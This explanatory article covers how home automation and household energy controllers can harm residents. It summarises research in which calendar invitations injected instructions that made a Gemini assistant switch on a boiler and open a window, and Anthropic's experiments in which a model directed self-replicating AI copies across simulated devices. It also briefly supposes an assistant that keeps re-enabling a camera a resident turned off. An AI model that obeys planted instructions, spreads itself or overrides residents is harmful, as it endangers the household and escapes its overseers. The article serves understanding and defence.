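# Automated homes and household energy systems: how they can harm their owners, and how they should be overseen

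## What does automation control in a home, and who gives the orders?

Home automation is the use of software to run household equipment such as heating, lighting, appliances, locks, cameras, alarms and, in some houses, solar panels and batteries. X10, a system from 1975, sent control signals to lamps and appliances over a house's electrical wiring. In 2011 the American company Nest Labs released a thermostat that built its own heating schedule from the residents' habits. Since 2025 Google and Amazon have been moving voice control of the home to large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, which can turn an ordinary sentence into a command. Each of these steps saves residents work but also leaves more of the house to decisions that no resident made, some of which can harm the people living there.

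In this example, a heat pump heats a house in a place with cold winters. The pump is an electric machine that moves heat from the outdoor air into the rooms, and an internet-connected thermostat controls it. Solar panels on the roof charge a battery in the garage. The front door has a smart lock, two cameras cover the porch and the back garden, and a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm hangs on the landing. A kitchen speaker runs a home assistant, which here means a language-model system, such as Google's Gemini for Home or Amazon's Alexa+, that turns requests into device commands. A woman owns the house, and her husband set up all the accounts on his phone. Her mother, who is eighty-one and has no app, lives on the ground floor.

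### One command, from sensor to heat pump

Home automation links sensors, controllers and actuators. In a heating system, a sensor measures the temperature of the hall. A controller, the software that reads sensors and determines what a device does, compares the measurement with a target. An actuator, such as a valve, a lock, a heater or a relay (an electrically operated switch), then makes a physical change. If the hall is at 17.5 °C at six on a January morning and the scheduled temperature is 20 °C, the controller closes a relay and the heat pump starts. When the hall passes 20 °C, the controller opens the relay again. The thermostat and heat pump can do all of this without an internet connection.

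The route is much longer when the mother tells the kitchen speaker to make it warmer. Amazon's guide for device makers, last revised in April 2026, describes the steps for a kitchen light, and a thermostat works the same way. Alexa, running in Amazon's data centres, interprets the words and creates a message called a directive. The directive names the operation, the new setting and the device, and includes information that authenticates the customer. It goes to a small program, the add-on, which is written by the device's maker or an independent developer and also runs on Amazon's servers. The add-on checks the authentication and passes the order to the maker's own cloud, which signals the thermostat. The relay in the house then closes, and a confirmation travels back so that Alexa can announce the result. The order passes through two companies' computers to reach a heat pump ten metres away,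 and a breakdown at either company can stop it.

Alexa also needs updates when a device changes without a voice command. If someone turns the light off at the wall or unlocks the door by hand, the device maker's cloud service can notify Alexa, and the app then shows the true state. Amazon makes this feature optional for makers, and without it an app may still show a door as locked after someone has unlocked it.

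Some orders can reach a device over the home network without going through its maker's cloud. Google lets makers supply control code that runs on a Google speaker or display and sends commands either straight to the device or through a hub, a box that relays messages to other devices. If the local route fails, the order goes through the maker's cloud. Google's documentation, written for Google Assistant, the predecessor of Gemini for Home, lists several limits. The speaker first needs a list of devices from the maker's cloud, and it may shut down the maker's code when memory runs short. Operations that require a second check on the user, such as a PIN, cannot take the local route. Amazon offers something similar through Matter, an industry standard that lets products of different brands communicate directly. Even with local control, a spoken request may need a company's servers to interpret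 it, whereas a wall dial does not.

### Four sources of orders

The simplest orders are fixed rules written by a person, such as keeping the house at 20 °C from six in the morning, locking the front door at eleven at night, or sounding the siren when smoke passes a threshold. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do. But it can fail in situations its author did not foresee, such as when a resident steps out at five past eleven without a key.

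Learned control bases its decisions on a model fitted to data or trained by trial and error. The Nest thermostat, an early household example, uses a motion sensor to estimate when people are at home and adjusts the heating to the pattern it finds. If someone is home all afternoon but doesn't walk past the sensor, the thermostat may turn the heating down. In the example house, this could happen to the mother in her ground-floor room. A learned battery controller decides how much to charge tonight by forecasting tomorrow's sunshine and electricity prices, and its forecast can also be wrong.

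People can also give a home assistant orders in ordinary language, and the range of these orders is widening quickly. Droid Life's *Another Google Home Update Brings Exciting New Features* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a user of Gemini for Home could have it preheat an oven or clear the heating mode on every thermostat with one sentence. Amazon has since opened a toolkit, still in preview, that lets device makers connect all their products' features to Alexa+. Digital Trends' *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* lists the lock brand Yale Home among the supported brands.

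The assistant can also set up orders that stay in effect after the conversation ends. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* (2026) describes a feature in which the user describes an event in plain words, picks the cameras that should look for it, and has the event start a routine, a stored sequence of device commands. TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* (2026) reports that since November 2026, personal assistants that connect through an interface called Google Home MCP can also create and manage such routines. The routine then runs like a fixed rule, although no person wrote out its steps and its trigger depends on a model's interpretation of an image.

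The fourth source is a remote operator, which is a manufacturer, electricity company or other firm that can legitimately command a household device from outside the house. Remote operators are best known for demand response, which means changing household electricity use on a signal from outside, usually to relieve the grid. On a freezing evening, when the whole region is heating and cooking, the electricity company might lower the thermostat in the example house by two degrees for two hours, or draw on the battery in the garage. About 20% of US households with smart thermostats, some four million, take part in such a programme, according to Parks Associates' *One in five homes with a smart thermostat are now enrolled*. Parks Associates, a market research firm, produced the underlying white paper with Resideo Grid Services, a vendor in this business, so the figure is best treated as a rough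 estimate.

A software update can also be an order from a remote operator. Early in 2026 Amazon began automatically moving some Prime members to Alexa+, which gave them a language model as their household assistant without their buying anything. Users who preferred the old assistant objected, and Amazon let them return to it with a voice command, according to Newsbeast's *Amazon Alexa+*. By Amazon's own account in Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026), the company has sold more than 600 million Alexa devices, and 97% of the devices it has shipped can run Alexa+.

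These sources can conflict. The schedule may call for 20 °C while the learned model has classed the house as empty, the electricity company has sent a signal for 18 °C and the mother has just asked for more heat. Someone has to decide in advance which order takes priority, usually the maker. Residents can intervene with an override, an action that cancels or replaces an automated decision, such as turning the thermostat dial. The design determines whether the new setting lasts until the next scheduled change, until the demand response event ends or until someone changes it again, and few residents find out which applies before they need to know.

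Official statistics suggest that most households have not gone this far. *Electronics in U.S. homes, by climate region, 2024* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), estimates that 47 million American households (36%) had at least one smart speaker in 2024. Only 8.2 million households (about 6%) used one to control temperature, and just under 12 million (about 9%) used one to control security systems, cameras or locks. Half of the households with a speaker controlled no device with it. These estimates are preliminary and exclude locks and thermostats that people control only from a phone. They come from a survey of nearly 17,000 households, described in EIA's *Residential Energy Consumption Survey (RECS)* (2026). In the European Union, Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) found that 14% of people aged 16 to 74 used an internet-connected home energy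 management system in 2024, and 12% used connected home security devices. Both sets of figures predate Gemini for Home and Alexa+.

### What has to keep working, and how it should fail

Four household functions are critical because their failure can injure someone before anybody can fix it: heat, power, a way out, and warning of fire or carbon monoxide. A bedroom that cools through a January night is dangerous for an 81-year-old woman, as is an alarm that fails to sound for anyone asleep. Other failures, such as a light turning the wrong colour, are only a nuisance. The critical functions also depend on one another, since a heat pump gives no heat without electricity.

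Which devices matter most depends on the season and on who lives in the house. Heating matters little in July, for example. A smart plug is critical if it powers an oxygen concentrator rather than a lamp, and the controller may have no information about which of the two it is switching.

Designers therefore give devices a fallback, which is simple, predictable behaviour for when normal control fails or is cut off. No single fallback suits every device. For example, a door that unlocks in a fire helps people escape, but it also lets burglars in and gives a burglar who knows this a reason to trigger the alarm. Keeping the door locked keeps burglars out but may trap the family. A handle that always opens the door from the inside removes much of this conflict, though it doesn't help firefighters get in. The other devices in the example house also involve trade-offs.

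| Device | A reasonable fallback | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | Hold a moderate fixed temperature using its own thermostat | Higher bills, since it ignores prices and absences |
| Battery | Stop charging and discharging | No stored power, possibly during a power cut |
| Front-door lock | Stay locked outside, open by hand inside | Rescuers and residents without a key must wait |
| Smoke and carbon monoxide alarm | Keep sounding on its own sensor and battery | No message to anyone who is away |
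| Cameras | Record to local storage, or stop | A possible gap in the record |
| Home assistant | Stop sending commands and leave switches and dials working | People who depend on voice control lose it |

Behind the fallback there may be a safety limit, a bound on temperature, pressure or current that something other than the controller enforces.

Alarms need separate treatment because even one that is working normally can report an emergency that isn't happening (a false alarm) or fail to report one that is (a missed event). Making a given sensor more sensitive generally reduces missed events but increases false alarms. A missed fire can kill, which is a reason to choose a sensitive setting, but a household may take the alarm down if burnt toast sets it off too often. Automation makes false alarms more harmful. If the smoke alarm in the example house also unlocks the front door, burnt toast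 could leave the house open to anyone on the street.

### Four meanings of "against the owner"

If the family wakes to a house at 12 °C with the heat pump off, an outsider may have turned it off. Such a hostile takeover can be carried out by a stranger with a stolen password or a former partner who still has a valid one. It can also happen through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the home assistant reads.

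The cause may equally be an honest error by a system meant to serve the household. Google's lists of fixes include small examples. Before one update, "turn off all the lights" could affect lights in a user's second home, and "turn off the kitchen" could cut smart plugs as well as lights, according to T3's *Google just upgraded its Home app with Gemini features*. Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026) reports that Google was still correcting a fault in November 2026 that made Gemini lose track of a conversation and mishandle a follow-up such as "turn them on again". Another change that month made Gemini ask the user a short question, such as which room they mean, where it had previously guessed. This is a sensible remedy, but it works only if somebody is there to answer.

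The heating may also be off because the electricity company chose to turn it off remotely, without any malfunction or break-in. The account holder had given the company permission to do this, perhaps two years earlier on a sign-up screen, but that night the company's interests differed from the family's.

The remaining possibility is that an AI system acts on an aim nobody gave it. An aim here means a result that the system's behaviour keeps steering towards, regardless of what happens inside the system. A home assistant would have such an aim if it repeatedly switched a camera back on after a resident had turned it off, in pursuit of something that no user, maker or attacker had asked for. A thermostat that leaves a bedroom cold because its maker trained it to cut bills is an honest error, since people chose its goal, though badly. The faults in Google's updates look like plain misreadings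 and don't need to be explained by an aim nobody gave the system.

The four cases feel the same to the family at six in the morning, and the thermostat's display may not distinguish them either, but their remedies have little in common. A stronger password, for example, won't correct a bad forecast or stop the electricity company from turning the heating down when the contract allows it.

The word "owner" is imprecise. In the example house, the wife holds the title, the husband holds the accounts, and her mother spends the most time there. Amazon's system identifies the customer by linking an Amazon account to an account with the device's maker, so legal ownership of the building does not affect whose orders the heat pump follows. The husband can change the heating from a hotel abroad, and with some camera models he can also watch live video of the porch and set off a 30-second siren. His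 mother-in-law can speak to the kitchen speaker or turn the dial. In a rented home the landlord may hold the accounts, and after a separation they may belong to someone who has moved out. An action that suits the account holder can then harm the resident.

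## Can outsiders, or people with a password, take control of a home?

Someone outside a house can gain access to its equipment by tricking the home assistant, by exploiting a flaw in a device or its maker's cloud, or by logging in with an account that still works. Security researchers have tricked a commercial assistant into running household equipment, and a hobbyist accidentally gained access to thousands of strangers' robot vacuum cleaners. A former partner whose login still works can control a home's equipment without any technical skill.

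### Hidden instructions for a home assistant

A language model's input combines its maker's standing instructions, the user's request, and any emails or calendar entries that the assistant fetches in one run of text. The model cannot reliably tell instructions from text it should only read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the fetched material, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them.

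Suppose the husband in the example house asks the assistant on his phone what the family has on this week. The assistant fetches the calendar, which includes an invitation from a stranger containing an instruction about the heating. If the model follows the instruction, the assistant sends the command with the husband's permissions. The stranger has not stolen a password, but the thermostat maker's cloud still receives a properly authenticated command, because authentication identifies the account that sent a command and not the person who originated it.

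Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested attacks on three versions of Google's Gemini-powered assistant, using only their own accounts: the web app, the phone app and Google Assistant. They sent calendar invitations that made the phone app switch on a boiler, open an internet-connected window and turn on the lights in an apartment. Other attacks started a video call that filmed the user, located the phone, deleted a calendar entry, and sent the titles of meetings and emails to an outside website.

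The researchers count 14 attack scenarios, but they did not run a new test for each one. They took the disinformation scenario from an earlier blog post, and they describe the phishing link and a self-spreading email attack as extensions of work they had already done. They carried out and filmed the three attacks on household equipment.

An attacker needed the target's email address, a laptop, less than a day's preparation and, by the researchers' estimate, the skills of a computing graduate. The invitation also had to reach the target's calendar, and the target had to do something ordinary, such as asking about upcoming meetings. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have replied. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people never change the default. The known-senders setting offers little protection against a spouse,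 a boss or a former friend, all of whom the researchers name as plausible attackers, because the calendar may already recognise their addresses.

These experiments date from early 2025, before Gemini for Home, and reached the home through the phone app rather than a kitchen speaker. They show a weakness in how such assistants work, but not whether the speaker in the example house would open a window today. Connected assistants can now also create routines in Google's system, so a successful injection could leave behind a routine that keeps running after the conversation ends. Nassi and colleagues describe a similar danger in false entries planted in an assistant's long-term memory.

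### How the researchers scored the danger

Nassi and colleagues rated the attacks using a method adapted from the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They judged each attack's effect on money, daily life, safety and privacy from negligible to critical, and took the highest of the four ratings as its impact. For likelihood, they averaged six factors, each scored from 0 to 3: the equipment needed, the skill needed, how often an opportunity arises, how much the attacker must know beforehand, the preparation time, and how much the victim has to do. They then used a grid to combine impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

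For the attack that opens the window, the paper's definitions give a laptop a score of 3, graduate-level skill 2, unlimited opportunity 3, knowledge of an email address 2, a day's preparation 3 and an everyday action by the user 2. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". The impact is critical, so the risk is critical too. Oddly, the researchers gave this top rating to the privacy risk, because somebody outside could photograph a resident through the open window, and rated the burglary risk one step lower, as severe.

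The table shows how Nassi and colleagues rated six of the attacks. The last column gives their estimated ratings for an assistant with the defences they propose.

| Attack | Impact | Risk as tested | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Filming the user through a video call | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Moderate | High | Low |
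| Turning lights on or off | Moderate | High | Low |
| Locating the user | Moderate | High | Low |
| Deleting or adding calendar events | Minor | Medium | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues rate 73% of the threats as high to critical, but ten of the fourteen threats they list, or 71%, fall in that range. Counting the video attack twice, since they ran it both by invitation and by email, would give 73%, which may explain the figure.

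The small discrepancy matters less than the fact that the "very likely" score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone carries it out. An unlocked farmhouse ten miles from the nearest road would score high on most of the same factors, though few burglars would go there. The researchers acknowledged that few attacks of this type had occurred outside research.

The impact scale also doesn't account for who lives in the house. Switching a boiler on counts as moderate, which seems fair for a healthy adult who will notice the bill. But switching the heat pump off on a January night could threaten the life of an 81-year-old asleep on the ground floor, and the researchers reserve a "critical" safety rating for threats to life. None of their fourteen scenarios receives that safety rating, but none involves cutting off the heat.

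The lower ratings in the last column are reasoned estimates that have not been tested. The proposed defences include asking the user to confirm actions that follow from outside material. Nassi and colleagues argue that an attacker facing the full set would need doctoral-level skill in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. On those assumptions, the likelihood falls to "unlikely" and no attack rates above medium. But the new average is about 1.17, close to the "unlikely" band's upper limit of 1.2, so if a single factor turned out one point easier for the attacker, the window attack would return to high risk.

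The researchers informed Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes. In a statement for the paper, the company called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to switch on a boiler. It also said it had given the work high priority and had deployed several layers of defence to all users, including extra confirmations for sensitive actions and software that looks for injected instructions. Google tested these defences internally, so the statement includes no outside measure of how well they work. In June 2026, researchers at SafeBreach, the security firm where Yair works, reported another way to plant instructions in Gemini on Android phones, and Google has since patched it, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

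### Flaws in devices and in their makers' clouds

An attacker who finds a flaw in a device or its servers does not need to deceive an assistant. Early in 2026, an engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to work out how the vacuum exchanged messages with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him an authorised user's access to about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Tech Times' *Programmer Accidentally Hacks 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums Using a PlayStation Controller*. He could see serial numbers, battery levels and maps of people's floors, and in some cases could watch and listen live.

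The owners could not have prevented this. A stronger password would not have helped, because the fault was in DJI's check on who may reach which machine. Encryption protected the data on its way to and from the servers, but the servers sent it to the wrong person. DJI's first patches were incomplete, and it closed the gap fully only after journalists showed that the access still worked. Tech Times reports no major misuse.

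An intruder who takes over a thermostat can see much less than one who takes over a camera, but can make the house cold. In 2025, US cybersecurity officials identified a critical flaw in certain Wi-Fi thermostats that could give an attacker full administrative control, according to CBS News' *Hackers have hijacked grocery store freezers and accessed France's blood banks*. CBS News reports no case of anyone using the flaw against a household.

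George Loukas, who heads a cybersecurity centre at the University of Greenwich, told CBS News that a hacker can do anything the device is already allowed to do. A device's permissions are therefore a useful guide to the worst case. If the husband's app can set the example house to 8 °C but can't switch off the smoke alarm, the same is true of an intruder who has only the app's powers. Intruders don't always need a technical flaw. Manny Niri, who teaches cybersecurity at Oxford Brookes University, blames many weaknesses on default or reused passwords and old software, and hackers got into the accounts of Ring camera owners to spy on and harass them.

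The clearest recent case of physical damage comes from supermarkets. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in hundreds of French shops. Les Mousquetaires, which owns Intermarché, said the equipment in about 150 of its stores went up to 50 °C for six hours, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack hits hundreds of supermarkets in France*. Carrefour counted 80 affected supermarkets, and Monoprix about 5% of its roughly 490 shops. The Paris prosecutor's office said the attack had spoiled food and caused fires. The head of Intermarché thought nationwide losses could reach tens of millions of euros in a single day.

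Danfoss, the Danish maker of some of the control systems, said they were running outdated firmware, the software built into a device. France's cybersecurity agency later extended its warning to other makers' equipment, according to Ekonomim's *Robot süpürgeden televizyona*, which carries a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Companies that maintain such refrigeration often have remote access to it, so that an engineer can check a temperature without driving to the shop. This access is convenient in much the same way as the husband's heating app, and it can be misused in a similar way.

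Less than a month later, a second attack spoiled food in supermarkets across Europe. In the same week, France's health service said that hackers had also compromised the national blood supply network. CBS News reports that alerts and backup systems kept the blood service's cold stores running and that it lost no supplies.

No one has shown that AI played a part in these refrigeration attacks. Ekonomim reports no evidence that a self-spreading AI program carried out the October attack, and says the attackers' identity and purpose remained unknown. Ordinary neglect may be enough to explain the attacks. Awogbemila's *Sour Grapes* describes ten flaws that the security firm Armis had found earlier in supermarket controllers from a different maker, Copeland. The flaws could have let hackers shut down whole refrigeration systems. Copeland released fixes for all ten and urged its customers to install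 them. Supermarket chains have staff or contractors whose job includes such updates, but in the example house the task falls to whichever family member notices the message.

### Does AI make these attacks cheaper?

Loukas told CBS News that one person using AI can now run an attack that once needed a skilled team working for weeks. The DJI case fits this claim, since Azdoufal was working on a hobby project with an ordinary coding tool and wasn't looking for a flaw. But it doesn't show how long he would have taken without the tool, and the mistake in DJI's permissions would have been there either way.

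Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) gives broader support. It covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that attackers who use AI can work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. Anthropic is well placed to observe misuse of its own models, but not of other companies' models. Its conclusion is also about cyberattacks in general, rather than attacks on homes. If attacks on businesses take fewer resources, criminals might attack more homes, or they might just attack more businesses.

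On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether an AI program could run on cheap household devices and spread between them without a data centre. The experiments tested separate parts of this idea. *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, describes them in detail.

Researchers tested whether such devices have enough computing power by buying 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, for about $55 each, and spreading one language model across them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 100-word reply takes about six minutes.

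In another study, a small language model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) set up a working copy of an AI system on eight of nine unfamiliar types of hardware. The hardware ranged from small developer boards to Mac computers and specialised AI processors.

To test the spread, the researchers built a closed network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a very large model with 744 billion parameters, directed the spread from one device to the next. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had made the break-in easy by leaving the devices without password protection, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

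In this last experiment, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each of the simulated devices, which were far too small for GLM-5.2 itself. None of the other freely downloadable models that Anthropic tried, including those small enough to fit on a TV box, completed the sequence without help from GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware therefore concludes that Anthropic hasn't shown a small model spreading by itself across household hardware.

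Anthropic expects this gap to close soon. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. In one test described by Scripps News, success rates for copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

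Even so, AI-driven malware looks like a poor way to take over many thermostats quickly. Anthropic estimates that, at the speeds measured on the TV boxes, the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up, and the larger model from the first experiment would need 71 to 150 hours. Conventional malware can start work within seconds of arriving, and a conventional worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. The AI version would also have to transfer files of several gigabytes, which makes it easy to notice. It could cope better with unfamiliar devices for which nobody had written an attack, but an attacker could get much of that advantage by using AI to write conventional malware.

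Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard and the University of Toronto, told Scripps News that AI adds speed and scale to an existing risk rather than creating a new one. He traces the risk to the devices themselves. Phones and computers have teams of engineers who design them to be secure and keep fixing them, while cheap connected devices often get neither secure design nor repairs. The only way to fix some of them is to throw them away and buy new ones. On the evidence so far, AI probably makes flaws easier to find and exploit, but no one has measured by how much for household devices.

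### Why strangers seldom pick one house

The experts who spoke to CBS News agree that criminals are unlikely to single out an ordinary household. Breaking into one family's heating takes effort and brings little money. Loukas worries more about a flaw in a popular product, which exposes every home that has it. A family can then be harmed without being targeted, much as individual Intermarché branches were. Solar inverters, the boxes that connect panels and batteries to the grid, are attractive to anyone who wants to disrupt a power supply because one flaw can expose many of them.

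Hackers have taken over household devices in large numbers before, but the household has usually not been the intended victim. In 2016 the Mirai malware infected hundreds of thousands of routers, cameras and other connected devices, which its operators used to attack targets elsewhere. More recently, a network called Kimwolf took over more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Schneier says that hackers also use connected appliances to mine Bitcoin or steal login details. The owner of a hijacked device may notice only a slow connection. Criminals who want the computing power have a reason not to tamper with the heating, since a cold house would prompt somebody to investigate.

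The prompt injection attacks on homes that Nassi and colleagues describe were demonstrations on their own accounts, and the OECD entry on the 2026 flaw also refers to demonstrations. Neither source records a criminal using the technique to control someone's home. However, a family might not recognise such an attack, because the thermostat may show only that the command came from the husband's account.

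### People who already have access

The experts' reassurance applies to strangers, but a former partner or a landlord has a reason to target a particular house and may already have access to the accounts that control it.

Suppose the couple in the example house separate and the husband moves out with his phone. He can still turn the heating down from his new flat, and if his wife turns the thermostat dial back up, he can lower it again a minute later. Her mother, whose room keeps getting cold, doesn't know why. He can also use the porch camera to see when his wife leaves and who visits, and set off its siren at three in the morning. If the lock allows remote control, he can unlock the front door.

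The husband doesn't need to hack anything. He uses a genuine account to send commands that the app was designed to send. A year earlier, he might have lowered the heating to 16 °C from a hotel to save money while the house was empty. Now he may send the same command to make his wife's life miserable. Because the two commands are identical, software that looks for intruders has little to detect. A patch or a filter against injected instructions won't help either, because the system is supposed to obey him.

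One partner can use cameras and locks to monitor the other while they still live together, and features that serve an ordinary family well can make this easier. A controlling husband can use the same status updates that show whether the door is locked to see that his wife opened it at two in the morning. Similar updates can show him that she adjusted the thermostat, and she may decide it's safer to stay cold than to change the setting.

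Landlords have some legitimate reasons to control a building's equipment remotely, such as preventing frozen pipes or letting in a plumber. But a landlord who wants a tenant to leave could use the same access to keep the flat cold, watch the entrance or change the door code. The tenant may have no right to replace the thermostat or the lock, and may not know which accounts can control them. Even the wife in the example house, who owns the building, may have to reset each device and set it up again under her own name to remove her husband's access, and he can still watch through any camera she misses.

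A former husband who loses access to the account could still pose a smaller risk through prompt injection. Nassi and colleagues include a spouse among the people who might use it to track someone, and the former husband's address may well be on the calendar's list of known senders. However, he would need more technical skill than he did with the app, and he would have to get past whatever defences Google has added since.

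Counts of hacking can't show how often account holders abuse their access, because this abuse involves no break-in. The EIA and Eurostat surveys don't measure it either, since they count people and households that use the devices, not residents whose homes are controlled through someone else's account. Evidence on frequency has to come from residents or the services that support them, and the result depends heavily on how abuse is defined. A survey that counts every threatening text message as technology-related abuse will produce a much higher number than one that covers only heating, locks and cameras. Residents may also not report abuse they haven't recognised, and those who do suspect it may have trouble proving it. The app's history could show who lowered the temperature and when, but a woman may need her husband's login to see it.

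## How does learned heating and battery control go wrong with no attacker?

Even without an attacker, learned control may stop the heating and leave a house cold because a sensor has missed someone, because conditions differ from those in its training data, or because its designers gave too little weight to discomfort. The same methods have cut heating energy by about a fifth in an occupied house, so households have a reason to want them.

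### How a learned controller picks a setting

A learned energy controller reads its sensors, predicts what the available settings would lead to, scores each prediction and applies the setting with the best score. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of two such controllers, each run for a month in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. The controllers worked from the indoor temperature, the electricity going to the heat pump and its backup heater, and a forecast of outdoor temperature and sunshine. They could change only the thermostat's target, in steps of half a degree. Every hour they used new readings to plan the next 24 hours, then applied the first step of the plan.

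The cost puts electricity and discomfort on one scale. For a controller that also estimates whether anyone is at home, a simple version is:

J = Σₜ [ pₜ · uₜ + w · oₜ · |Tₜ − Gₜ| ] · Δt

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| J | Total cost of a plan, which the controller tries to make as small as possible |
| Σₜ | Sum over every time step t in the plan |
| pₜ | Price of electricity, in dollars per kWh |
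| uₜ | Electric power used for heating, in kW |
| w | Price of discomfort, in dollars per degree per hour |
| oₜ | Estimated occupancy: 1 if someone is at home, 0 if the house is empty |
| Tₜ | Predicted indoor temperature |
| Gₜ | Target temperature |
| Δt | Length of a time step, in hours |

The Indiana version had no occupancy term. The residents had set a schedule of 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day. Electricity cost $0.15 per kWh, and the formula added a charge for the highest power draw in the plan.

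Unlike electricity, discomfort has no market price, so someone has to choose one. For one controller, the researchers fixed it at $3 per degree per hour after trying values in simulation. The other controller recalculated it every 12 hours, looking for the lowest price at which a standard comfort formula predicted that fewer than 10% of people would be dissatisfied. It then raised that price by 10% for the day and used only a fifth of it for the night, when the residents accepted a cooler house.

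The two controllers also represent the two main ways of building such a system. Model predictive control fits a model of the house to past measurements, then uses it to search for the cheapest plan. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, receives a score after each one (usually the negative of the cost), and adjusts itself to score higher. Trying out settings in an occupied house in winter would make the family uncomfortable, so developers often train the controller in a simulator. Mulayim and colleagues instead trained theirs to imitate the existing thermostat, using a month of records, and then let it adjust itself daily in the house. Their controller also contained a model of the building, so the two methods overlap.

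### The cheapest plan for an empty house

Suppose the couple in the example house are away for the weekend and the mother is ill in bed. It is −10 °C outside and 20 °C inside. The house loses 0.2 kW of heat for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and it stores 4 kWh per degree. Dividing 4 by 0.2 gives a time constant of 20 hours, which is how long the unheated house takes to lose about 63% of the temperature difference between indoors and outdoors.

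The motion sensor registers nothing, so the occupancy model classes the house as empty and the controller stops the heat pump. After t hours, the indoor temperature is:

T(t) = −10 + 30 · exp(−t/20)

The 30 is the starting difference from the outdoors, and the exponential shrinks it as time passes.

| Hours without heating | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 °C |
| 2 | 17.1 °C |
| 4 | 14.6 °C |
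| 8 | 10.1 °C |
| 12 | 6.5 °C |
| 22 | 0 °C |

The formula leaves out heat from the mother's body and from appliances. 400 watts of such heat would make the house less than a degree warmer after eight hours.

The controller has minimised its cost correctly, given a false estimate that nobody is home. Holding the house at 20 °C takes 6 kW of heat. If the heat pump delivers 3 kWh of heat for each kWh of electricity, it draws 2 kW, which at the Indiana price comes to $2.40 over eight hours. With oₜ at 0, the discomfort term disappears, so leaving the pump off costs nothing and is the best plan. With oₜ at 1 and discomfort at $3 per degree per hour, the same eight hours without heat would cost about $127, so the controller would keep heating.

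The saving is less than $2.40, because the heat pump must eventually replace the heat the house has lost. Warming the house from 10 °C back to 20 °C would cost nearly $2, leaving a saving of about 42 cents.

Treating occupancy as yes or no makes the error worse. A controller could instead multiply the discomfort penalty by the probability that someone is home. With these numbers, a 2% chance would be enough for it to choose heating.

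Turning the heating off completely is also harsher than what some products do. When a Nest thermostat senses that nobody is home, it can switch to a preset Eco Temperature, according to Google's *Learn about Eco Temperature, Eco when away and how to change settings*. The mother's room would then cool only to that temperature, though someone may have chosen it for an empty house. Mulayim and colleagues did not let their controllers set a temperature below 17 °C, which the example house would reach in about two hours.

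### People the sensors miss

Many thermostats detect people with passive infrared sensors, which respond to warm bodies moving. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) cites an earlier finding that such sensors registered people only 33% of the time when they were present, but wrongly registered someone in an empty space only 3% of the time. A lack of detections is therefore weak evidence that the house is empty. To compensate, the study assumed that residents had stayed home during short gaps between detections. The longest gap it tried filling this way was two hours, which would help someone reading on the sofa but not someone in bed all day.

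The best field evidence comes from a house in Texas, where researchers alternated weekly between ordinary control and control based on occupancy sensors for 20 months. A separate device recorded whether anyone was there. The sensors missed people 47.4% of the time, according to *Long-Term field testing of the accuracy and HVAC energy savings potential*. Around midnight they missed almost everyone, because sleeping people barely move, and the study found that these misses significantly compromised comfort.

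The sensors' overall accuracy was much higher, at 83.8%. If these figures follow the usual definitions, the house must have been empty for about 90% of the measured time, so overall accuracy mostly reflects how well the sensors recognised an empty house.

A single missed detection does little harm because a house cools slowly. The example house loses only about 1.5 degrees in its first hour without heat. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Occupancy Sensor Errors on Energy Savings and Thermal Comfort*, Pinheiro, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on field data. Missed detections had no immediate effect on comfort, but when they were frequent, the temperature stayed more than 3 °C from its target for extended periods.

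More sensitive sensors would miss fewer people but waste more energy on empty rooms. In *Quantifying the impact of occupancy sensor errors on energy savings*, Pinheiro, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran over ten thousand simulations across seven climate zones. They found the best balance between energy and comfort at moderate sensitivities, from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 would detect everyone, but they calibrated their models of occupants and sensors on a single Texas home. That range may still be wrong for the mother, because a missed detection is far more dangerous for her than a wasted hour of heating.

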